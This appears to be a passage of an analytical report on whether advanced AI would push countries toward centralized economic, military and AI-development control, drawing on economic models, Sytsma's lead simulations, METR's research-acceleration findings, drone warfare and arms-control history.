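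Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers, each running one business, such as a café. Common ownership lets headquarters coordinate the cafés, which multiplies the value of everyone's effort by λ. But managers who own their cafés have more reason to work at improving them, because they would keep some of the benefit if they broke with headquarters. The share they could earn alone is α. If a manager's knowledge can't be transferred at all, local ownership is always better in the model. If it can, and headquarters can keep track of *K* cafés, central ownership is sure to be better when

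λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

If headquarters can track only 20 of 100 cafés and α is 0.5, coordination has to make effort more than 7.5 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, a factor of just over 1.5 is enough.

The result is convincing for a chain of cafés but much less so for a country, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that coordination brings the same gain whichever businesses it joins together, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Prices already handle most of what a café and a steelworks need to coordinate. AI could also help managers do more on their own, which would raise α. And if millions of people and firms use AI to invent products and change their plans, there will be more to know, so a planner with much better AI may still fall behind.

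Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have more than 40 percent today. This suggests that better information favors bigger firms, though several large retailers still compete with each other. Central control also didn't prevent bad decisions at the top of Mrs. Fields, which expanded too fast, made a heavy loss in 1988, and closed many stores.

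Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local even if AI makes every decision. A drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds, before a distant controller could respond. This limits central decision-making but does little to disperse power, because one ruler can still command a thousand drones that each choose their own targets. For Hayek, leaving decisions to people on the spot meant leaving them to people with interests of their own. AI could let a ruler delegate local decisions without giving such people power.

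### False reports and shared weaknesses

The problem Hayek described would have hampered central planners even if everyone had told them the truth. Soviet planners also had to deal with factory managers who hid how much they could produce, because a plant that beat its target got a higher one the next year. Faster computers would not have corrected these false figures. AI could help detect them by checking reports against satellite images, payments and electricity use. If AIs also did the work and wrote the reports, nobody would falsify them to protect a career, provided that the AIs were loyal to the planners.

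Until then, people can use an automated system for their own purposes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how China's pandemic apps, which were supposed to control disease, gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022 local officials in Henan, trying to hide a scandal, reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest about their frozen savings.

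Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that AI can't reliably pick out a regime's opponents. If 10 people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99 percent accurate will find nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then ignore most of the alerts or anger many citizens, which makes tight control hard to maintain. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would produce only about 10 false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they claim that no amount of computing power can solve this problem. They are more convincing when they argue that people change their behavior once they know what the system looks for, which makes it hard to keep the error rate that low.

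Centralization can also give enemies an easier target. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a proposal to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, at a single compound in the American desert. Satellites could easily spot the compound, and China might attack it before the project succeeded. A government could avoid this problem by spreading its data centers around the country, but flaws in the AI would be harder to protect against. If copies of one model ran the army, the banks and the power grid, a rival who found a way to fool one copy could fool them all. Using several independently built models would reduce this danger but lose some of the savings of a single system.

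### When rulers need fewer soldiers and workers

Rulers who gave ordinary people a share of power often got willing soldiers and skilled workers in return. Von Knebel argues that automation would remove these benefits. A military that fights with drones would depend less on soldiers who believe in the cause. If AI also does the research, democracies would lose any advantage they had in developing weapons, and autocracies may be quicker to deploy controversial ones. An economy run largely by AI would depend less on educated workers, who would lose bargaining power. Von Knebel thinks democracies' advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a dictatorship process the amount of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

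If democracies lost their advantage over dictatorships and the two became equally strong, competition would favor neither, and domestic politics would decide which one a country had. Dictators would have less reason to share power, but countries would have to adopt dictatorship to keep up only if sharing power made them weaker.

AI could give centralized systems an advantage if it left most people without jobs. A democracy would probably spend a great deal on supporting them, while a ruler who didn't need their votes or their work could spend the money on chips and weapons instead. The size of this advantage would depend on economic growth. If AI made an economy ten times larger, its government could give everyone today's average income for a tenth of output. If the economy barely grew, providing that income would take nearly all of its output. Dictators have expenses too, such as paying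 for the loyalty of the people who keep them in power, though AI police might reduce that expense.

Even with automation, limited governments would keep their older advantage in attracting investment. Data centers and chip factories are expensive, and investors are more willing to pay for them where a ruler can't seize them. But competition for capital could protect investors' rights without protecting anyone else's. The parliaments that made loans cheaper in the eighteenth century represented lenders and landowners, and most people couldn't vote for them.

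### Dictators' mistakes and independent experiments

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) disputes that AI will fix dictatorships' problems with information. Governments need feedback on whether their policies work. Democracies get it from elections, the press and protest, while dictators suppress much of it and need substitutes. AI seems to offer one, but the leader's ideology affects what the system measures and how officials read the results, so it may simply repeat the leader's prejudices while appearing objective. AI can be just as biased in a democracy, but the people it harms have a better chance of getting it corrected.

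Farrell and colleagues give the example of Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi said owed much of its success to big data and AI. Some officials met their targets by moving villagers into city apartments, where the villagers fell back into poverty. Mistakes like this can be disastrous in war. Farrell and colleagues think Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 partly because Vladimir Putin misjudged Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army.

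They were writing about systems that mostly sorted and scored data. A more capable AI could question officials, notice contradictions and forecast the results of a policy. It might even advise a dictator better than a minister could, because it has no career to lose by delivering bad news. But the engineers who built and adjusted it would have careers to lose. It would probably help most with physical facts, such as the size of a harvest, because a government can check those independently, while a dictatorship has no such check on what frightened people privately think.

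Centralized systems may also try fewer ideas. If an approach to a problem has a 10 percent chance of working, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, but ten copies of an AI that all make the same choice still have only a 10 percent chance. A sensible central authority would order its copies to try different approaches, much as the Manhattan Project pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once. But it can't easily reproduce a rival who continues with an idea after the authority has rejected it. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but the much smaller OpenAI was first to turn it into a widely popular chatbot. If Google had controlled all AI research, the public might have waited years longer for one.

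The advantage of decentralization is hard to weigh against the savings from scale. It should be larger when nobody knows what will work, and smaller when success depends mainly on building more of something familiar. The Soviet economy did better at steel than at electronics for much the same reason. Central control might therefore help a country in a long war that depends on production but hurt it in a period of rapid invention.

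### A single national AI project

Rivalry with China has led some Americans to propose merging the leading AI companies' work into one government-led project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024 in "IV. The Project", an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks superintelligence will decide who dominates militarily. *Situational Awareness* compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological edge in the Gulf War, when 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi soldiers died.

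Aschenbrenner argues that private companies can't protect such a technology from Chinese spies, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A single project could also pool chips and researchers, and it could slow down for safety without worrying about domestic competitors. Aschenbrenner has another reason that would apply even if the United States had no rivals. He doesn't want a chief executive to command the most powerful weapon ever made, and he trusts the courts, laws and military traditions that already restrain the government's use of nuclear weapons.

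In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organization Forethought concludes that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, but calls this very uncertain. It also doubts that merging would do much to help the United States stay ahead, since China might respond by merging its own projects.

Suppose the United States is 24 months from superintelligence and China is 36. If merging the American AI projects makes their work 25 percent faster and China doesn't react, the American lead grows from 12 months to about 17. If China speeds up by 25 percent too, the lead shrinks to less than 10 months, and both countries have less time for safety work. A merged project might also be slower than expected, because it would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

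The effect on security is just as unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target, and China might start attacking it earlier. The government could also help several companies protect themselves. Forethought, which doesn't specialize in security, says it could be wrong about this. Aschenbrenner's case would be much stronger if a single project were the only way to keep models from being stolen, since a lead is worth little if the rival can copy the models.

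Many of the details would depend on the project's design. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous. Forethought suggests that a project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but asks what would stop a powerful enough project from ignoring such rules. It would be harder for the project to eliminate competitors than to abolish rules.

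Forethought also rejects Aschenbrenner's view that a government project is inevitable. The government could contract with several companies, as it does for aircraft. Rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two companies could share the market and both profit.

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so he may still be right. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions, finds that his forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than his political ones. As of December 2026, the United States and China each still have several competing AI developers. Neither government has yet found the rivalry between the two countries dangerous enough to merge its developers. No country has tried a merged project, so nobody knows whether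 they are giving up an advantage.

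## How large AI's advantage would have to be

Even without a merged project to measure, we can work out how much stronger AI-enabled centralization would have to make a country's rivals before the country would have to centralize too.

The relevant advantage is that of centralized AI over the best decentralized use of AI, not over having no AI. Suppose that AI in the hands of many firms and army units would make a country 3 times as strong as it is today, and that a single central system would make it 3.3 times as strong. An otherwise equal rival with the central system would then be 3.3 times as strong as a country that refuses AI altogether, but only 10 percent stronger than a country that uses decentralized AI.

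### A rule for when refusal costs too much

A decisive contest is a war, or a confrontation short of war, whose loser gives up something it can't easily recover, such as its independence. Let *h* be the chance that a country faces one in a given year, and let *d* be how much declining to centralize adds to its chance of losing. The chance that declining to centralize causes a defeat in any year is then *hd*, and the chance of avoiding such a defeat for *T* years is (1 − hd)^T.

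Centralizing has a cost too, which we can express as a share of what defeat would take. If conquest would end a people's self-government and centralization would take away a quarter of it, the cost is 25 percent. Declining is too costly when this share is below

1 − (1 − hd)^T.

Suppose a decisive contest has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and refusing centralization raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. Over 20 years, refusal then has about an 8 percent chance of causing a defeat. A people should accept centralization only if it would be less than 8 percent as bad for them as defeat. If the yearly chance of a contest is 10 percent and refusal adds 50 points to the chance of losing, the threshold rises to about 64 percent, and even a very unwelcome arrangement could be better than refusing.

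| Highest cost of centralizing worth accepting, over 20 years | Refusal adds 5 points to the chance of losing | Adds 20 points | Adds 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% yearly chance of a decisive contest | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| 5% yearly chance | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 10% yearly chance | 10% | 33% | 64% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for AI. The length of time considered matters as much as the inputs. A people who thought centralization was half as bad as defeat could refuse to centralize for about 170 years in the 8 percent case, but less than 14 years in the 64 percent case.

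The rule leaves out several things, most importantly that a country can centralize and still lose. Suppose two centralized rivals would have even odds. In the 64 percent case, a country that refused to centralize would then be certain to lose any decisive contest and would have an 88 percent chance of defeat within 20 years. Centralizing would reduce that chance only to 64 percent, so it would be worth at most 24 percent of what the country would lose if defeated. The same correction lowers the 8 percent threshold to about 6 percent.

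The rule also treats *h* as fixed, although weakness may make an attack more likely. It does not account for timing, even though the losses from centralization start at once and defeat may come late or never. And it assumes that one group bears all the losses, though a ruler may gain from centralizing while the ruler's subjects lose a great deal.

The contest function from the model of war and taxation gives a rough idea of how large an advantage these cases require. Centralization would add 20 points to an evenly matched country's chance of losing if it made the country's rival 2.3 times as strong with an exponent of 1, or 33 percent stronger with an exponent of 3. To add 45 points, it would have to make the rival 19 times as strong with an exponent of 1, or 2.7 times as strong with an exponent of 3. In the earlier example of firms with coordination costs, by contrast, one giant firm was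 only about 3 percent more productive than many large ones. With an exponent of 3, an advantage of that size adds only about 2 points to the chance of losing. Even with a 10 percent yearly chance of a decisive contest, the 20-year threshold would be about 4 percent.

A modest gain in efficiency therefore can't make centralization compulsory for people who strongly dislike it. Centralization would have to bring a large military advantage, or a small one that grows.

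### When a faster-growing rival pulls ahead

An advantage in economic growth compounds. If a country's economy grows at 3 percent a year and its rival's grows at 5 percent, the rival's economy doubles in relative size in about 36 years. If the rival's economy grows at 30 percent, doubling takes about 3 years.

| Rival's yearly growth | Other country's yearly growth | Years for the rival to double its relative size | Growth in relative size over 20 years |
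|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 36 | 1.5 times |
| 30% | 3% | 3 | 105 times |
| 30% | 28% | 45 | 1.4 times |

In the first row, a country has a generation to notice that it is falling behind and change course. In the second, it could fall hopelessly behind between two elections. But growth of 30 percent against 3 percent is what one might expect between a country with very advanced AI and one without it. If decentralized AI also produced very fast growth, the third row would fit better, and the pressure to centralize would be no greater than it is between two ordinary economies today.

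### When a temporary lead lasts

Countries that lead in a new technology usually lose their lead as others copy it. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Sytsma (2026) models when a lead in AGI would fade and when it would reinforce itself. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Sytsma assumes that AGI can completely replace human workers and stays under its operators' control.

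The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it, and in their hardware, such as chips and data centers. Better AI is easier to deploy widely, and wide deployment provides experience that improves the AI. The leader also earns more and can spend the extra income on hardware. But the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up in deployment.

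When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on the first two gaps. Write *x* for the gap in quality and *z* for the gap in deployment. After any head start has ended,

yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − bz.

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the follower closes each gap, β is how much deployment improves the leader's AI, and ρ is how much better AI helps deployment. If *a* and *b* are positive, the lead grows when βρ is greater than *ab* and fades when it is smaller. Suppose the follower would close a fifth of each gap every year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead eventually shrinks by about 10 percent a year. If they are both 0.3, it eventually grows by about 10 percent a year. The lead also grows if *a* is negative, meaning better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying. Researchers call an extreme form of this an *intelligence explosion*.

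A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect its lead, because a leader that reinvests enough of its income can add chips and power stations faster than the follower can afford to.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start was 3 to 24 months. In 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the scenario, the two blocs tended back towards equality. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Even a 3-month head start led to such a gap in 39 to 46 percent of runs.

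These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. In five eighths of the range for the technology gap, AI progress is self-reinforcing, and every such run diverges in this model. More than half of the remaining runs converge. Sytsma had no data for the strength of the feedback between quality and deployment, so the simulations draw both β and ρ from anywhere between 0 and 1.

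The results are more useful for showing what drives extreme outcomes. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and most of the others depended on reinvestment in hardware. Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower starts restricting the leader's access to chips and infrastructure once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it.

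The model compares a leader with a follower and does not include centralization, but it suggests when a small gain from centralization would matter. A country that loses three months by keeping its AI developers separate will probably catch up if leads fade, but those months could decide the outcome if leads compound. The same is true of a country that loses three months to the bureaucracy of a merged project.

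### Nuclear weapons and alliances

Sytsma leaves open whether an economy 100 times as large would let a country conquer its rivals, noting that the answer depends on deterrence, institutions and political choices. The model also leaves out alliances.

Nuclear weapons mainly reduce *h*, the chance of a decisive contest. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a war that threatened the survival of either. Russia's economy shrank by roughly 40 percent in the 1990s, but no foreign power tried to conquer it. A country that can destroy its attacker's cities can survive even if it is much poorer and worse organized than its rivals.

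AI could weaken this protection by helping an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, but the attacker would need to destroy nearly all of them. Suppose a country has 100 hidden warheads and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. On average 5 would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 0.6 percent. At 99 percent per warhead, that chance rises to 37 percent. These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. An attack on the defender's communications could disable many warheads at once, so the country might lose its deterrent even if its missiles survived.

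Deterrence also has limits unrelated to AI. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small loss is hard to believe, so a stronger rival could still take disputed islands, impose bad terms of trade or make a country depend on its technology. But smaller losses also make refusal less dangerous, and a people might accept many of them rather than give up self-government.

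Alliances protect countries without nuclear weapons, as the coalition that freed Kuwait did, but that protection might not last long against a rival that grows much faster. Suppose an alliance doubles the strength facing a rival, and every member grows at 3 percent a year. A rival growing at 5 percent a year would cancel out the benefit in 36 years, and one growing at 30 percent would do so in 3. A fast-growing member could keep the alliance strong for much longer, but the others would then depend on that member, which might ask them to adopt its systems in return for protection.

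### Copying models and absorbing them

If a follower can obtain the leader's AI models quickly, the leader has little time to use its advantage. Freely available Chinese models, for example, let a country use capable AI without building its own. In Sytsma's model, faster copying closes the gap in quality sooner.

Copying models does not protect a reluctant country if the advantage comes from central control itself. A model is also of limited use without enough chips to run it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies run their models, including unreleased ones, with far more computing power than the public does.

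Armies may take a long time to benefit from AI even when they have good models. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023) compares AI with electricity, another *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and depends on changes in related technologies. These technologies affect armies through many separate innovations, such as better communications and weapon controls, and by making the industries that supply the armies more productive. Most of the benefit comes late because people have to learn new skills and reorganize their work. Electrical innovations took many decades to spread through the armed forces.

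Political scientists disagree about who gains from this process. Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz argue that technologies driven by private companies spread quickly and so reduce the gaps between armies. Ding and Dafoe reply that a country can have a technology without using it well. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for the military to exploit electricity as fully as Britain did. Russia did keep up with Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, which makes it less likely that Russia was generally bad at adopting new technology, though this comparison covers only two technologies.

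If AI follows the same pattern, *d* will be small for years, and countries will have time to see whether centralized armies do better. When the advantage arrives, it should go to countries with plenty of skilled workers, AI companies and infrastructure. Armies would have to follow technical standards set by civilian industry, which does more than they do to develop the technology. None of this obviously favors a centralized state. Britain led in military electrification even though its civilian electricity supply was a patchwork of local undertakings.

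AI could spread faster than electricity did because it can do some of the work of adoption itself, such as writing the software that connects it to older equipment. But it can't quickly replace a fleet of ships or persuade officers to give up their commands.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect small leads to grow is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of this acceleration to help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

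METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to improve on than ordinary work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks that competitors would copy its methods if they knew them, and that secrecy can slow them down.

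Doubling overall progress would require much more than twice the research work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding new methods, the work required is the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times as much. Because easy ideas run out, Cotra thinks the present figure may be around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

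This calculation strengthens the case for pooling chips in a single project. If AI can multiply research work tenfold while computing power lags behind, chips for experiments become the main limit. Cotra's formula implies that if a government pooled the chips of three equally large companies, the merged project would find new methods about 1.7 times as fast as one company doing the same amount of research work. This speedup could matter a great deal if leads compound, but it would be smaller if companies already learned from each other's discoveries or if a merged project tried fewer ideas.

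But Anthropic accelerated while competing with several other companies, so the METR study is evidence that a country can have fast AI progress without merging its developers. The study can't show whether the leading company's advantage is growing, because other companies may be speeding up just as much.

Faster progress pressures governments to decide early. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. In Sytsma's simulations, restrictions worked better the sooner a follower imposed them. A government that waits for proof that centralization gives its rivals an advantage might therefore act too late.

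Good evidence may also become harder to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are getting better at AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. A rival's secret models would be even harder to judge. Anticipatory adaptation may therefore lead governments to centralize because they fear an advantage that does not exist.

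### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's new command

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence of how much autonomy helps in battle. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organization in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a unit needs fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and an autonomous drone can finish its attack after losing the link. The advantage may shrink as defenders look for countermeasures, but an army that refused autonomy altogether would have been at a disadvantage.

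It is much less clear whether drones work better under central control. By 2025, Ukrainian units earned points for confirmed strikes and could spend them on equipment of their choice in a government-run online marketplace. Russia relied more on mass-producing a few standard designs. In 2024 it also created a central organization called Rubicon to develop drone tactics and spread them through the army, and Ukrainian soldiers came to regard it as a serious threat. Ukraine has centralized some of its effort too, with a separate drone branch of its armed forces. Neither side has won decisively after years of fighting. Since Russia has far more people and money, even a clear Russian victory would not prove that its way of organizing drones was better.

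The United States is bringing its scattered drone programs together. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technological change. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date it will begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by January 7.

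This timetable fits Ding and Dafoe's expectation that absorption will be slow. Drones had been central to the war in Ukraine for years before the announcement, and the Pentagon has allowed another year just to get a headquarters working. Training and equipping the rest of the armed forces will presumably take much longer.

Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt after the battle of 1415, in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. As Vincent points out, France eventually won the war. It had almost four decades to recover and build up its siege artillery. Losing one battle to a new weapon did not force France to copy it, because France survived long enough to find a different weapon.

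The new Autonomous Warfare Command is a modest example of administrative centralization. It would put one headquarters in charge of work now spread across the armed forces, though *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component. The command could also shift some political power. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo states that if legislation doesn't come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could then centralize much of its drone work without a new law, although Congress would still control the money.

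## Agreements not to adopt a weapon or technology

Less than two months after the Pentagon announced its Autonomous Warfare Command, governments met in Geneva to discuss restricting autonomous weapons. Rivals can avoid having to adopt a technology to keep up with each other if they all agree not to adopt it. This *coordinated restraint* has worked for some weapons and failed for others.

### Why rivals adopt what they would rather avoid

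Suppose two countries each decide whether to adopt a new weapon. A reluctant country would rather do without it as long as its rival does too. An opportunistic country wants to be the only one that has it. The table gives one country's yearly payoff in arbitrary units.

| | Rival abstains | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Country abstains | 10 | 0 |
| Country adopts, if reluctant | 8 | 4 |
| Country adopts, if opportunistic | 15 | 4 |

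An opportunistic country does better by adopting, whether or not its rival adopts. Two such countries therefore both adopt and get 4 each, though each would have got 10 if both had abstained. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Two reluctant countries can safely abstain if they trust each other. But if one thinks the chance that the other will adopt a weapon is more than one in three, it should adopt the weapon too. Suspicion alone can therefore lead two countries to adopt a weapon they both dislike. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the U.S. and China can do without trust if an agreement makes each confident that the other is constrained.

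Even opportunistic countries may abstain if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each values next year's payoff 10 percent less than this year's and will adopt the weapon permanently if it catches the other cheating. A cheater gains 5 a year until its rival finds out and loses 6 a year afterwards, so cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for at least eight years. Inspections make it harder to keep the secret that long. Penalties can deter cheating even if the two countries never deal with each other again. If a cheater has a one-in-four chance of being caught in a given year, a penalty of more than 20 outweighs that year's gain on average.

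The threat of retaliation deters a country from cheating only if its rivals could still hurt it after discovering the cheating. If two years of secret work could give a country a permanent and decisive lead, a rival that found out in the third year could do little about it.

### When inspection makes a country less safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main reason countries seldom limit their weapons is that inspectors checking a country's compliance might also see things it wants to keep secret. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which they find incomplete because a country can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

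In their model, one state can try to arm in secret, and its rival can respond by arming too or by going to war. Without inspections, an agreement can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment. The attempt costs *k*, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

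Detection has to be better when a weapon is quick to build or would change the balance of power. For instance, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters much less when a rival already has a hundred.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Suppose a country needs at least a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation, but any inspections that gave it more than a 40 percent chance would endanger its rival. The two countries can't make a deal, though both would be better off with one. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

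In one striking example, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security service that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to look there, because the same service had hidden the weapons programs. But Saddam also had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

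Some arms control agreements succeeded during the Cold War. Talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded by 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. Mobile missiles were harder to find, so the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but then realized that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead allowed much narrower access, including the use of a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

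The evidence on Iraq is strong, because captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The evidence on the missile treaty is less clear. Gorbachev came to power between the failed talks and the successful ones, and his wish for better relations could explain both the treaty and the new Soviet tolerance of inspectors. Officials who dislike an agreement can also use secrecy as an excuse.

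### Warships, gas, germs and nuclear weapons

| Agreement | Military value forgone | Ease of detecting violations | Parties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | High, but rivals gave it up too | Easy for whole ships, hard for their exact size | 5 | Held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Chemical weapons: ban on use (1925) and possession (1993) | Low against protected troops | Moderate, with inspections | 193 for the 1993 ban | Countries destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; some use continued |
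| Biological weapons: ban on possession (1972) | Low for most armies | Very hard, with no inspections | Nearly 190 | Large secret Soviet program |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Very high | Fairly easy at declared plants, harder at secret ones | About 190 | Nine nuclear-armed states today |

The Washington treaty limited battleships and other large warships. Britain and the United States could have equal tonnages, Japan three fifths as much, and France and Italy about a third each. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that the same powers never agreed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Navies moved some of their spending to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number.

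Japan came to resent its lower quota and withdrew from the treaty. It then built the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the weight limit. American intelligence knew that Japan was building new battleships but badly underestimated their size and guns. A similar grievance could wreck an AI agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

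Poison gas is the clearest example of how restraint can last because a weapon is of little use. The main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield, because masks protected soldiers, contaminated ground slowed an advancing army, and the enemy could retaliate. Around the same time, Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against troops who had little protection and could not retaliate in kind. Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used it even after joining the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Bans on gas were evidently much weaker where gas was useful.

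The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because they were slow and unpredictable and it already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and then expanded its own program, hiding much of it in a nominally civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because inspections might expose its defensive research and companies' secrets, which is the same dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe.

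Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that countries can forgo something very useful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could not have built a bomb anyway, so the informative cases are countries that could have. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began weapons work and stopped, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs. American protection made abstaining safer than it would have been for a country on its own, and in some cases the United States also pressed countries to abstain. The treaty let five countries, including the great powers, keep their weapons.

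Catching a violator achieves little if nobody responds. In a paper skeptical of arms control, the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense research organization, argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP, 2026). In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019.

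### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are militarily valuable and hard to detect. The same drone may need a pilot or choose its own targets depending on its software, and an army could change that software soon after inspectors left.

The Geneva talks ended on November 21, 2026. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks took place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

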